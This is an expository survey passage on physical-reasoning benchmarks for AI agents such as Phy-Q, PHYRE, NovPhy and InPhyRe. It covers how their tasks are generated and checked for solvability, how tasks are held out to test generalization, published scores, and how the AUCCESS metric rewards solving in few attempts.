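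The method cannot yet express every Phy-Q rule. Its vocabulary has words for hitting, rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing, but none for being lighter or taller than something else. The generator treats small and large round blocks as interchangeable, so template 7.3 would look like an ordinary rolling task. The method also cannot express template 11.5, because the first shot changes what the second can do, and Gamage and colleagues leave such interdependent sequences to future work. Both templates are meant to test whether the player prefers the right solution to the alternatives, but a chain of events describes only what happens in that solution, not why the player should prefer it.

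### PHYRE's two tiers

PHYRE does not define its templates by rules, but it does control their difficulty. It has two *tiers*, each of which combines a set of allowed actions with a set of tasks that can each be solved by at least one of those actions. The first tier, PHYRE-B, contains the one-ball puzzles, in which an action consists of three numbers, and the second, PHYRE-2B, contains the two-ball puzzles, in which an action consists of six.

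The designers require that fewer than half of the tasks in any two-ball template be solvable with one ball. Without this limit, an agent could solve a two-ball template with the first ball and put the second where it has no effect, and its success would not be evidence that it can plan with two balls.

To apply the limit, the designers must decide whether a task is solvable. They cannot try every placement, so a program samples random ones and estimates how often they succeed. A placement counts as a success only if it still works after a shift of half a pixel in any direction. In the one-ball tier, the program treats a task as solvable if at least about one random placement in 100,000 succeeds. In the two-ball tier, the threshold is about one in a million. A task in the two-ball tier may therefore have a one-ball solution that is too rare to count.

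Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two-ball templates are strictly harder than the one-ball templates, but the limit on one-ball solutions does not guarantee this, because fewer than half of the tasks in a two-ball template may still have one. A template's designer can set a stricter condition and have the program exclude all such tasks. The results do show that the two-ball templates are harder on average. In one set of test splits, a random agent solved 7.7% of the one-ball tasks and 3.2% of the two-ball tasks within ten attempts. Part of that gap may come from having to guess six numbers instead of three, rather than from harder physics.

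On PHYRE, *DeepPHY* tests vision-language models only in the one-ball tier, so its results there do not show whether those models can plan with two balls.

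## How tasks vary within a template

Designers vary the tasks within a template so that an agent can't pass them all by memorising one shot. Each task must still be solvable and, in Phy-Q, solvable by the same physical rule as the others. Phy-Q and PHYRE mainly vary where the objects are. Some later benchmarks also vary how the objects behave, which can help show whether an agent has learned any physics or only where to aim.

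### Phy-Q's task generator

Xue and colleagues supply the program that generates Phy-Q's tasks, so other researchers can make more than the standard 100 per template. Unlike the blocks, birds and pigs, the platforms vary in shape and size. PHYRE's programs vary the position, size and orientation of bodies.

Moving objects freely would spoil many tasks. For example, a pig that the player should reach only with a rolling block might end up where a bird could hit it directly. Each template's hand-written constraints prevent this, partly by limiting where objects may stand. In template 7.3, the player has to choose the smaller of two round blocks, so the constraints would need to keep both within the bird's reach.

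The generator also adds distractors at random positions. They give the agent something irrelevant to aim at and make it harder to recognise a task by its appearance. The designers have to choose them carefully, since a spare round block near the pig in a rolling task could offer a second solution or get in the way of the intended one.

Xue and colleagues do not report an automatic check that each generated task is solvable. Volunteers in their study each played 32 tasks and passed almost all of them within five attempts. This result suggests that impossible tasks are rare, although the volunteers played only a small sample of the 7,500.

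The generator changes the positions of objects but not which one is correct. In every task from template 7.3, the correct block is the small one, and it is always the same size. An agent can pass by learning to hit the round block of that size, without connecting size with weight. To test whether an agent has made that connection, a designer would have to change which block is correct, for example by making the small one of stone and the large one of a much lighter material.

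### PHYRE's test of solvability

The program that checks whether PHYRE's tasks are solvable counts only *stable solutions*, the placements that still work after a half-pixel shift in any direction. The scene is 256 pixels wide.

*Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a small change can matter. In one PHYRE task, a small red ball fails to knock the green ball off its platform and a larger one succeeds, but the larger ball also fails if the agent places it slightly further to the left. Without the stability check, a task might count as solvable because of a single placement that no agent could reasonably be expected to find. The check shifts only the position, so a solution that needs an almost exact radius can still pass.

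Bakhtin and colleagues define a task's solvability level, *s*, as the probability that a random valid action is a stable solution. Ideally they would test whether *s* is above zero, but no number of failed actions can prove that it is exactly zero. They therefore choose a small constant, *p0*, and test two hypotheses, that *s* is at most *p0* and that *s* is at least 2·*p0*. The program samples random actions until a binomial test, which calculates how probable the observed number of successes is at a given success rate, rejects one of the hypotheses at the 5% level. The task counts as solvable if the test rejects "at most *p0*" and as unsolvable if it rejects "at least 2·*p0*". In the unlikely event that it rejects both, the task counts as solvable.

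Bakhtin and colleagues set *p0* to 10⁻⁵ for one-ball tasks and 10⁻⁶ for two-ball tasks, to match their own sense of what makes a task solvable. The table shows the binomial test for one-ball tasks.

| Random actions sampled | Expected successes if *s* = *p0* | Expected successes if *s* = 2·*p0* | Solvable if the successes number | Unsolvable if the successes number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 or more | (no verdict possible) |
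| 150,000 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 or more | 0 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 or more | 4 or fewer |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 or more | 12 or fewer |
| 1,571,000 | 15.7 | 31.4 | 23 or more | 22 or fewer |

One success within about the first 5,100 actions is enough to conclude that a task's rate is above *p0*, because a task with a rate of *p0* would produce one that early less than 5% of the time. If no action succeeds, the program has to try about 150,000 before it can reject the task. Tasks with a rate between *p0* and 2·*p0* tend to take longest, but the program always reaches a verdict by about 1.57 million actions, whatever the number of successes. Two-ball tasks require ten times as many actions in each case.

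The PHYRE paper says that the test needs at most 1/(32·*p0*) actions, which is 3,125 for one ball. This is probably a misprint, since the true maximum is close to 16/*p0*, about 500 times higher. A task with a success rate of 2·*p0* would produce no successes in 3,125 actions 94% of the time, so a run of failures that long is almost no evidence that the task is unsolvable.

If the program applies the test after every action, its overall chance of a wrong verdict is higher than 5%. A wrong "unsolvable" verdict means the designers lose a usable task, but a wrong "solvable" verdict does little harm because the program gives it only after finding at least one stable solution.

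Most tasks are much easier than the threshold requires. In the two-ball tier, about 0.3% of random actions succeed, which is 3,000 times the tier's threshold, *p0*. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an ideal agent that always tries a working action first if its list contains one. With fewer than 100,000 random actions on its list, it solved every one-ball task and 95% of the two-ball tasks. If a one-ball task were exactly at the threshold, a list of 100,000 random actions would contain no stable solution 37% of the time, so few one-ball tasks can be that hard.

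The test shows that a solution exists, but not that it uses the physics the designer had in mind. The *Author Response for PHYRE*, a reply to reviewers who wanted an analysis by reasoning skill, says that a task can probably be solved in several ways, some of which may exploit unidentified biases. It cites CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple objects, where some models seem to have found shortcuts instead of reasoning in steps.

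### Looking for a master solution

To rule out master solutions, which are single actions that solve many of a template's tasks, PHYRE samples a million random actions for each template and plots a histogram of how many of its 100 tasks each action solves. An action that solved 90 tasks would appear near the right-hand end, and an agent could do well on that template by always repeating it, without looking at the scene.

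Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that two-ball tasks generally need more diverse solutions than one-ball tasks. Part of the difference may come from the sampling. A million actions are enough to try about 100 values for each of the three numbers in a one-ball action, but only about 10 for each of the six numbers in a two-ball action, so the sample is more likely to miss a narrow master solution in the two-ball tier. Because tasks in a template share a layout, the designers accept that some will share solutions.

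The check can detect only solutions with fixed coordinates. The rule "drop a large ball just to the left of the green one" gives a different action in each task, so it would not show up in the histogram, yet an agent that can locate the green ball could use it throughout a template. Moving the green ball cannot distinguish an agent that has memorised this rule from a person who understands collisions, because the rule still works and the person might drop the ball in the same place. If gravity pointed upwards, the rule would fail, but the person would put the ball underneath the green one.

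### New physics in familiar scenarios

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) makes changes of this kind to Angry Birds. It applies eight *novelties*, or changes the agent has not met before, to the first five Phy-Q scenarios, from single force to sliding. Each novelty represents one level of a classification from SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA on AI that can cope with the unexpected.

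There are 40 combinations of novelty and scenario. Each has a template with the novelty and a normal counterpart without it. A generator that works like Phy-Q's produces 350 tasks from each of the 80 templates.

The templates follow two rules. First, the player must not be able to avoid the novelty. Gamage and colleagues explain this with bowling, where a change to the ball, the lane or the pins affects every successful throw, but a change to the colour of the ceiling does not. Second, the solution must change between the normal template and the novel one. In one rolling template, for example, round wooden blocks become magnetic, and the player can use the pull of a wooden block to help a stone one up a ramp. This second rule has a drawback, because an agent can detect the novelty just by noticing that its usual shot has stopped working. Gamage and colleagues accept this because they are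 mainly interested in whether agents adapt.

Agents complete *trials* that begin with 1 to 40 normal tasks and then switch to 40 novel ones, and they start afresh in each trial. The learning agents train beforehand on the normal tasks. Some are then frozen, some continue training during the trial, and others use NAPPING, a component designed for adapting to novelty. The 47 human volunteers, none of them experienced players, had only four novel tasks per trial.

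The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in the second half of the novel tasks, averaged over the five scenarios. Eagle's Wing is a heuristic agent from the AIBIRDS competition.

| Novelty | What changes | People | DQN, frozen | DQN, still training | DQN with NAPPING | Eagle's Wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 40 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 | 5 |
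| Actions | An upward air current gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 | 8 |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 | 30 |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the right | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Environments | Gravity points upwards | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals | The air current pushes down instead of up | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| Events | A storm pushes objects to the right after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 12 |

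The frozen network performs fairly well with a new colour and badly with most changes to how objects move. The designers made sure the old solution would stop working, so these failures are not strong evidence that the network lacks understanding. Agents that can learn during the trial are more informative. Ordinary further training helped a little with some novelties, while NAPPING raised the pass rate from 6% to 73% when the fan appeared.

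The zeros for the slingshot and gravity novelties have a simpler cause. Gamage and colleagues explain that their adaptive agents aim with the testbed's trajectory planner, which assumes the normal setup. An agent could work out that gravity had reversed and still miss. The random agent, which picks its own release points, passed 3% of the reversed-gravity tasks, more than any other agent.

The network with NAPPING did better than people on magnetic blocks, but it had far more practice. When it had played only as many novel tasks as the volunteers, it had not caught up with them. The learning agents were also told when the novelty began, whereas the volunteers had to notice it themselves, which they did correctly in 96% of trials, usually on the first novel task.

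The volunteers were least likely to notice the stronger air current in the single force scenario, where they only had to adjust their aim slightly. Those who missed it adapted as well as those who noticed it. A player can therefore handle a small change by adjusting each shot based on the last, without working out what is different. Larger changes, such as reversed gravity, better test whether a player can reason about new physics.

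Another agent, Naive Adapt, has no model of the physics. Once the novelty begins, it tries combinations of a target object, a high or low trajectory and a delay until one solves a task, then repeats that combination until it fails. It still passed 61% of tasks with recoloured objects, 33% with magnetic blocks and 29% with the reversed air current, partly because moving the objects within a template often leaves the correct target and trajectory unchanged.

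### Learning a new rule from examples

An agent in NovPhy discovers the new physics by acting. In *InPhyRe*, a benchmark for vision-language models, the model instead has to infer the rule from example videos. It then sees the first frame of another video and answers a multiple-choice question about a collision.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, use collisions that break the laws of physics because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. They run each collision in a physics simulator and alter the objects' motion at the moment of impact. There are seven such scenarios, with about 2,000 questions each:

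- An object hits a stationary one of equal mass and keeps its full speed, when it should stop.
- Two objects collide head-on and start to spin.
- An object's vertical speed increases when it hits a vertical wall.
- Only red objects break the law of momentum conservation.
- Only red objects can pass through others.
- An object takes on the appearance of the one it hits.
- A large, light object bounces off a small, much heavier one.

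The last of these follows ordinary physics, but the larger object is not necessarily the heavier one. Although the question states which object has more mass, almost all the models did considerably worse than on a version in which the objects behave as their sizes suggest. Moving the blocks in a Phy-Q template could not reveal this kind of reliance on size, because in Phy-Q the larger of two similar blocks of the same material is always heavier.

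Sreekumar and Boddeti tested 13 open models with 1 to 25 billion parameters. Without examples, the models scored above 80% in only 6 of 39 combinations of model and normal collision scenario, where random guessing would score 25%. With three examples of normal collisions, each with a question and answer, several models scored close to 100%. With examples of impossible collisions, most did worse than they had on normal ones, though Qwen2-VL still scored above 90% in nearly every scenario.

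High scores like these may not mean that a model has inferred the rule. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated videos but kept the questions and answers, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of model-scenario pairs, so the models were mostly using the text. Each scenario asks about one particular change, such as what happens to an object's vertical speed at a wall, so the example answers largely reveal the answer to the test question. Varying the wording and shuffling the options does not prevent this. PHYRE's designers look for the same weakness when they search for a master solution.

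In another experiment, the examples contained only videos and randomly chosen answer options, which were included to show the model that it should pick one. Almost every model did much worse. Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that the models learn little from visual input, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret because the random options may have misled the models.

They also tested five commercial models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano and three versions of Gemini Flash, with two examples each, and report that all of them failed in every scenario except the one with spinning objects. But by their own figures, Gemini 2 Flash scored 98% on the wall scenario and 87% on the one that separates size from weight. It scored only 16% and 11% on the scenarios in which red objects follow different rules. Those scenarios include examples of both kinds of behaviour, so the model has to work out which rule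 applies instead of repeating one answer. These are small or inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier, and the results do not show how the strongest current models would do.

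## What is held out: three tests of generalization

An agent tested on the same tasks it trained on can pass by remembering them. Researchers therefore *hold out* some tasks, which the agent does not see until the test. The choice of held-out tasks determines what a good score can show, and it differs between PHYRE and Phy-Q.

A test of *within-template generalization* gives the agent new tasks from templates it has trained on. The layout and goal stay the same, and only details such as the objects' positions are new. A test of *within-scenario generalization* uses unseen templates, but the agent has trained on other templates from the same scenario, which share a strategic physical rule. A test of *cross-template generalization* also uses unseen templates, but no training template is guaranteed to require the same physical idea. Phy-Q and PHYRE both test within-template generalization, and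 each adds a harder test, which is within-scenario for Phy-Q and cross-template for PHYRE.

Xue and colleagues call their two tests *local* and *broad* generalization, terms from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which places kinds of generalization on a spectrum. Local generalization means handling "known unknowns" within a single task, such as a familiar puzzle in which a block has moved, while broad generalization means handling "unknown unknowns" across a broad category of related tasks. By that standard, a Phy-Q scenario is a narrow category, since it has at most eight puzzle designs that share a solution idea, all in one video game.

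### Three bounces to train on, three to test

The bouncing scenario has six templates. The agent trains on 6.1 to 6.3, and its test consists of tasks from 6.4 to 6.6.

In template 6.1, the bird has to bounce off a flat surface onto a pig on a slope. In 6.2, it has to hit a low surface and rebound upwards to the pig, and in 6.3 it has to bounce off a slope into a pouch that holds the pig. In the test templates, the bird has to bounce off a flat surface onto a pig on a flat surface (6.4), rebound upwards to a big pig (6.5), or bounce off a slope onto a pig on a slope (6.6).

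Every type of bounce in the test also occurs in training. Template 6.6 combines the sloping bounce of 6.3 with the sloping resting place of 6.1, and 6.5 differs from 6.2 mainly in the size of the pig, which the bird may have to hit harder. An agent that had only memorised good shots for 6.2 might still pass some tasks from 6.5, and that would count as broad generalization.

Other test templates are further from anything in training. The table compares five of them with the training template whose solution is most similar.

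| Test template | Most similar training template | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (bouncing) | 6.2 | The pig is bigger |
| 13.4 (clearing paths) | 13.2 | The player clears the path with one bird instead of two |
| 7.4 (relative weight) | 7.3 | The small round block rolls on a flat surface, with no slope |
| 9.4 (relative width) | 9.2 | The bird fits through the upper opening instead of the lower one |
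| 14.2 (adequate timing) | 14.1 | The player has to hurry instead of wait |

The changes in 13.4 and 7.4 seem to make the task simpler. But in 9.4, an agent that learned in training to aim for the lower opening will pick the wrong one, unless it noticed that the width of the opening determined the right choice. Adequate timing has only one template on each side of the split.

Phy-Q has 41 training templates and 34 test templates, with at most four training templates per scenario. The lower-numbered templates are always used for training. An average over the fifteen scenarios therefore combines some where the test templates are very similar to the training templates with others where they are quite different.

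Phy-Q's within-template test is simpler. A separate network trains on the first 80 tasks of each template and is tested on the last 20.

### PHYRE's splits and scores

In PHYRE, a single agent trains on tasks from many templates. For the within-template test, it trains on 80% of the tasks from each of a tier's 25 templates and is tested on the rest. For the cross-template test, it trains on every task from 20 templates and is tested on every task from the other five. Both tests use 2,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks. Researchers may use 400 of the training tasks to adjust an agent's settings, but Bakhtin and colleagues discourage using the test tasks for this. PHYRE comes with ten such splits, called *folds*, and the standard result is the average over all ten.

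PHYRE's score, AUCCESS, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when an agent needs fewer attempts. In 2019, Bakhtin and colleagues' deep Q-network scored 77.6 on one-ball tasks from familiar templates and 36.8 on tasks from unseen ones, while random play scored about 13 on both. Some of the network's score on unseen templates may not depend on looking at the scene, since a simple PHYRE agent that ignores the scene on those templates scored 18.5.

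The deep Q-network did much better on unseen templates, scoring 56.2, when it kept learning during the test. After each task, it trained further on the results of its own attempts, up to 100 per task. Each of the five test templates supplies 100 tasks, so the templates were new only at the start. The score therefore reflects both what the network could do before it saw a template and how quickly it learned the template, and quick learning is not evidence that it already understood the relevant physics.

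Later researchers trained their networks on how objects move as well as on whether an attempt succeeded. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks*, built RPIN, a network that predicts each object's path. Ahmed, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Reasoning Using Dynamics-Aware Models*, trained a deep Q-network both to predict success and to learn which actions lead to similar chains of events. The table shows AUCCESS scores averaged over the ten folds.

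| Agent | One ball, familiar templates | One ball, unseen templates | Two balls, familiar templates | Two balls, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Deep Q-network (2019) | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| The same, learning during the test | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |
| RPIN (2020) | 85.2 | 42.2 | – | – |
| Ahmed and colleagues' best network (2021) | 86.2 | 41.9 | 77.6 | 24.3 |

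Between 2019 and 2021, the best scores among agents that do not learn during the test rose clearly only on familiar templates. On unseen one-ball templates, the best score rose by 5.4 points, less than the standard deviation across folds. On unseen two-ball templates, it rose by about one point.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported 56.3 on unseen one-ball templates and 84.2 on familiar ones in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*. Their network was a vision transformer, a general-purpose image classifier. It judged from a picture of the scene, with the red ball already in place, whether the attempt would succeed, and did not predict any motion. The 56.3 is not directly comparable with the table because Li and colleagues give RPIN's score as 50.9, while Ahmed and colleagues give it as 42.2. The two papers probably used different sets of folds.

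*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, a December 2023 survey by Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, describes RPIN as quite far behind the vision transformer, with AUCCESS scores of 42 and 56. In Li and colleagues' own figures, the vision transformer led by about five points. No later result seems to have beaten an AUCCESS of 56.3 on unseen one-ball templates or 86.2 on familiar ones.

### Scores on Phy-Q

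Xue and colleagues tested four learning agents on Phy-Q. Two were deep Q-networks and two were *relational* networks, which have an extra module for picking out relations between objects. One agent of each type received screenshots, and the other received a symbolic map showing which type of object is where.

Learning agents with symbolic input passed about 33% of new tasks from familiar templates on average, and those with screenshots passed about 24%. On unseen templates, the pass rates fell to 14% and 12% with symbolic input and to 10% and 9% with screenshots. The three heuristic agents that had won the AIBIRDS competition passed only 14 to 15% of the new tasks from familiar templates, but on unseen templates they passed almost twice as many tasks as the learning agents.

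The heuristic agents don't train, so for them only the selection of tasks differs between the two tests. Their pass rates rose, so the test templates were probably no harder than average, at least for agents that follow hand-written rules. Harder tasks are therefore unlikely to explain why the learning agents' pass rates fell.

The heuristic agents' lead on unseen templates comes largely from the single force and multiple forces scenarios, in which the player only has to hit the pig. Without those two scenarios, the pass rate was 11.4% for Eagle's Wing and 10.2% for Bambirds. Xue and colleagues take the heuristic agents' results as a sign that rules extracted by people generalize very well, because the programmers had never seen the Phy-Q tasks. A pass rate of about one in ten is weak support for that claim. Two of the learning agents also finished ahead of Datalab, another heuristic agent,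 on the Phy-Q score, which leaves out the same two scenarios.

Melnik and colleagues found no attempts at Phy-Q beyond the designers' own agents, and there seem to be no later results on its standard tests. The best agent on record is still Bambirds, with a Phy-Q score of 14, compared with 100 for the average person.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in I-PHYRE, the benchmark in which the player removes blocks. They tested agents on ten games that differed from the training games only in the objects' positions and angles. One agent's average reward stayed at 862, and another's fell from 862 to 763, while random play earned about 360. The agents did worse on games with new designs.

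### From a failed test to a missing rule

Xue and colleagues conclude that learning agents struggle to learn the physical rules behind the tasks. Their argument has two premises:

1. An agent that had learned a scenario's rule from the training templates would solve the scenario's unseen templates.
2. The learning agents fail most tasks from the unseen templates.
3. Therefore, they did not learn the rule.

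The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is the weaker one, and Xue and colleagues state it as an assumption. The second is well supported, although the agents did better than chance, so they may have learned a rule in some scenarios, or part of a rule.

**Aiming.** An agent could know that it should hit the round block and still miss it. The designers tried to prevent this by making templates in which hitting the right object is enough, wherever the bird strikes it. Volunteers, who could see the bird's predicted path, needed fewer than two attempts per task on average. The learning agents did not see this path and had to learn which launch angle reaches which point. Angles that worked in the training layouts may be wrong when the target is somewhere else.

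The results suggest that aiming mattered. The heuristic agents beat the learning agents in the single force and multiple forces scenarios, where the solution is to shoot the pig and there is no subtler rule to learn. Researchers could test this explanation by having the network choose an object to hit and letting the game's flight-planning module set the angle. If pass rates on unseen templates then rose sharply, poor aim would account for many of the earlier failures.

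**Perception.** An agent might also misread an unfamiliar scene. On Phy-Q, symbolic input removes much of this difficulty, and it helped on familiar templates. But agents given symbolic input still fell from about 33% on familiar templates to 12% and 14% on unseen ones, so misreading screenshots cannot explain most of the drop.

Li and colleagues' 2022 experiments on PHYRE provide stronger evidence. They gave a video classifier up to eight snapshots, taken one second apart, of what happened after the ball was placed. With all eight, it scored about 95 on both familiar and unseen templates. Eight snapshots will often show the ending, so the classifier may only have had to recognise success, but it could do that on unseen templates too. With only the first snapshot, it scored 74 on familiar templates and 46 on unseen ones. It therefore struggled with new templates when it had to predict the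 motion, which is what intuitive physics is for. When the team trained another network to predict the motion, its error was seven times as large on unseen templates as on familiar ones.

An agent that trains on one to four templates may not have enough evidence to work out the rule. This is consistent with both premises and with the conclusion that the agent never learned the rule. But the results then show only that these networks did not learn the rules from this training, and networks of this kind may still be able to learn them.

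The training was also short. In the within-template test, Xue and colleagues stopped it after at most 16 rounds of 100 episodes, or about 1,600 episodes per template. Bakhtin and colleagues' network had the results of 100,000 placements on each of 2,000 tasks, or 200 million in all. The Phy-Q agents' 33% pass rate on familiar templates also suggests that they had often not mastered the puzzles they trained on, so they may often have had little to transfer.

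People acquire physical reasoning from infancy, so dividing the volunteers' tasks into training and test templates would not have measured how well they generalize, and Xue and colleagues did not do so. The volunteers' success shows that someone with years of everyday experience can find the solutions, but not that three templates are enough for an agent that starts without that experience.

An agent could also learn a correct rule that is narrower than the designers intended. "Fly through the lower opening" works for every task in template 9.2 but fails in 9.4. An agent that follows this rule has learned something, but not that the opening must be wide enough. The infants who understood that height matters when an object goes behind a container, but not yet when it goes inside one, had similarly partial knowledge.

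The Phy-Q results suggest that what the agents learned was closely tied to particular templates. They do not show how much of the agents' difficulty came from a lack of physics knowledge and how much from poor aim or lack of practice. On PHYRE, the snapshot experiment makes it more likely that the agents lacked knowledge of physics.

The same caution applies to inferring from success on unseen templates that an agent understands the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that their vision transformer learned some general knowledge about space, for instance that a red ball should be placed close to moving objects to affect them. Placing the ball this way would raise an agent's score on almost any PHYRE template, even if the agent couldn't predict which way anything would roll.

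### Does PHYRE's harder test ask for untaught physics?

Xue and colleagues object that the training templates in PHYRE's cross-template test may lack the physical rule that a test template needs, so their argument does not directly apply to that test. If none of the 20 training templates involves a lever, for example, an agent could learn everything in them and still not know how to use one.

Some later work supports this objection. *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025) uses PHYRE scenes to train and test a model of how objects move. It reports that the scenes are challenging partly because they cover only a limited range of the possible interactions.

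In PHYRE's defence, Bakhtin and colleagues point out that all its tasks follow the same physics. An agent that had learned how balls and bars behave could work out what a lever does from how bars turn when hit, even if no training template had featured a lever. On this view, the test measures whether an agent has learned the physics itself, and it is worthwhile partly because some solution ideas are missing from training. A robot in a kitchen may also meet kinds of situation it did not train on.

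PHYRE agents also have the advantage of training on more templates, 20 at once compared with at most four for a Phy-Q agent. An unlucky split cannot explain the whole gap, either. On a split one standard deviation easier than average, the original network would score 46.5, still about 31 points below its score on familiar templates. Phy-Q has a single fixed split, so the effect of luck on its results cannot be estimated.

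A failure on Phy-Q is easier to interpret, because the agent has seen other puzzles with the same solution idea. Success on PHYRE's unseen templates would be more impressive, but it is hard to tell from a failure there what the agent lacks.

### Holding out the whole benchmark

General-purpose vision-language models can attempt these puzzles without training on any of them, so every template is new to them. *DeepPHY* therefore merges PHYRE's within-template and cross-template test sets into one set of 1,000 one-ball tasks. It also simplifies the action to a choice of one of 64 grid cells and one of eight ball sizes, which gives 512 possible actions.

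*ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepPHY to compare several general-purpose models, with up to ten attempts per task. Random choices solved 10.8% of the PHYRE tasks, Claude Opus 4 solved 10.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.1% and GPT-o3 30.8%. Within ten attempts, Bakhtin and colleagues' trained network had solved 81.4% of tasks from familiar templates and 34.5% of those from unseen ones. GPT-o3, with no special training, came close to the older network's result on unseen templates, but the comparison is rough because the coarse grid makes lucky guesses more common. These general-purpose models all date from 2025, and no PHYRE scores seem to have been published for their much stronger successors.

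Xu and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on PHYRE and I-PHYRE and paired it with a second model that predicts whether a proposed action will succeed. Its success rate on PHYRE rose from 5.9% to 39.5%. They then tested it on four other physics games without further training, which requires broader generalization than any test in PHYRE or Phy-Q.

The skill carried over unevenly. In the commercial Angry Birds, the trained model cleared 35% of the levels, compared with 18% for both the untrained model and random play. In Kinetix, where the player controls motors and thrusters, it succeeded in 19.5% of tasks, slightly below the 21.4% for random play. A larger version reached 71% in a game of pool, where random shots succeeded 48% of the time. Xu and colleagues stress that 71% is more than double GPT-o3's result, but GPT-o3, at about 26%, did worse than random play.

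## Telling understanding from trial and error

An agent can fail a puzzle because it had the wrong idea, because it carried out the right idea imprecisely, or because it lacked information that it could not get by looking at the scene. In the earlier PHYRE puzzle, the green ball sits on a platform that is walled off on the left. An agent that drops its own ball onto the green ball's right side has the wrong idea. An agent that drops it too far left to touch the green ball has the right idea but poor aim. If the green ball were much heavier than it looked, a well-placed ball might fail to move it, and the agent could learn this only by trying.

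Successes are ambiguous too, because an agent with enough attempts will solve some puzzles by luck. Phy-Q aims to make precision unnecessary, so that a single attempt shows whether the agent has the right idea. PHYRE allows many attempts and gives more credit to agents that need few.

### Strategy and dexterity in Phy-Q

Xue and colleagues distinguish strategy, which is working out a plan, from dexterity, which is the precision needed to carry it out. In their example, a snooker player decides where the white ball should go and where it should stop, then has to strike it accurately enough to get it there, so a beginner may understand the shot and still miss.

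The precision a puzzle requires matters when comparing agents with people. On one view in cognitive psychology, people predict motion only roughly and need practice to become precise. If a puzzle needs a very exact shot, a person's failure is weak evidence about their reasoning, and a program that can repeat a shot exactly has an advantage unrelated to understanding physics.

Phy-Q reduces the need for dexterity in two ways. A player only has to hit the right object, not an exact point on it, and the trajectory planner helps find a release point that sends the bird there.

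Repeated attempts also don't improve an agent's score in Phy-Q. A learning agent plays each test task once, using the shot it rates highest. The heuristic agents play each task five times and the random agent plays it 50 times, but Xue and colleagues average the results, so the extra plays make the score steadier without raising it.

These measures don't entirely remove the need for dexterity, since the learning agents probably had trouble aiming. Predicting roughly how far a ball will roll or where it will land is also part of intuitive physics, but Xue and colleagues deliberately avoid tasks that depend on precise prediction, so an agent that knows round blocks roll but has little idea how far could do well on some of the rolling tasks.

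Xue and colleagues criticise PHYRE for the opposite choice. They argue that even an agent that knows the physical rule behind a task will need several attempts, so the benchmark encourages dexterity more than strategy. PHYRE's half-pixel stability check does offer only modest protection against solutions that require great precision. But the extra attempts may measure more than dexterity, depending on how the agent uses them.

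### How AUCCESS rewards few attempts

A PHYRE agent can make up to 100 attempts at each task. Bakhtin and colleagues combine the results into one score, AUCCESS, which is higher when the agent succeeds in fewer attempts.

For every number of attempts *k* from 1 to 100, let *s*ₖ be the percentage of tasks that the agent has solved within *k* attempts. Each *s*ₖ gets a weight:

*w*ₖ = ln(*k* + 1) − ln *k*

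AUCCESS is the weighted average, the sum of all *w*ₖ·*s*ₖ divided by the sum of all *w*ₖ.

The sum of the weights is (ln 2 − ln 1) + (ln 3 − ln 2) + … + (ln 101 − ln 100). Every term cancels except ln 101 and ln 1, and ln 1 is zero, so the sum is ln 101, or about 4.62.

Now consider a single task that the agent first solves on attempt *n*. It contributes nothing to *s*ₖ for smaller *k* and counts in full from *n* onwards. Only the weights from *n* to 100 matter, and by the same cancelling they add up to ln 101 − ln *n*. The task therefore earns this credit:

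(ln 101 − ln *n*) / ln 101

An unsolved task earns zero, and AUCCESS is the average credit over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

| First solved on attempt | Credit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| Never | 0 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts lowers the score by the same 15 points out of 100, so an agent loses as much by needing two attempts instead of one as by needing 100 instead of 50. About half of the weight falls on the first ten attempts, so an agent that always needs more than ten cannot score above 50.

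Two agents can get the same score in ways that suggest different kinds of understanding. Suppose one agent solves half of the tasks on its first attempt and never solves the others, while a second agent solves every task on its tenth attempt. Both score 50. The first agent seems to know what to do in some tasks and to have no workable idea in the rest. The second may start with a rough idea of every task and refine it, or it may have a good search method. The full curve of *s*ₖ distinguishes the two agents. The first agent's curve is flat at 50%, while the second's jumps from 0 to 100% at the tenth attempt. Bakhtin and colleagues publish these curves, along with the share of tasks solved within ten attempts.

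### What chance alone achieves

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier attempts, an agent fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Its chance of solving the task within *k* attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to an agent that guesses blindly, where all tasks are equally hard.

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved within 10 attempts | Within 25 | Within 100 | Expected AUCCESS |
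|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 7% | 26% | 6 |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% | 17 |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | almost 100% | 60 |

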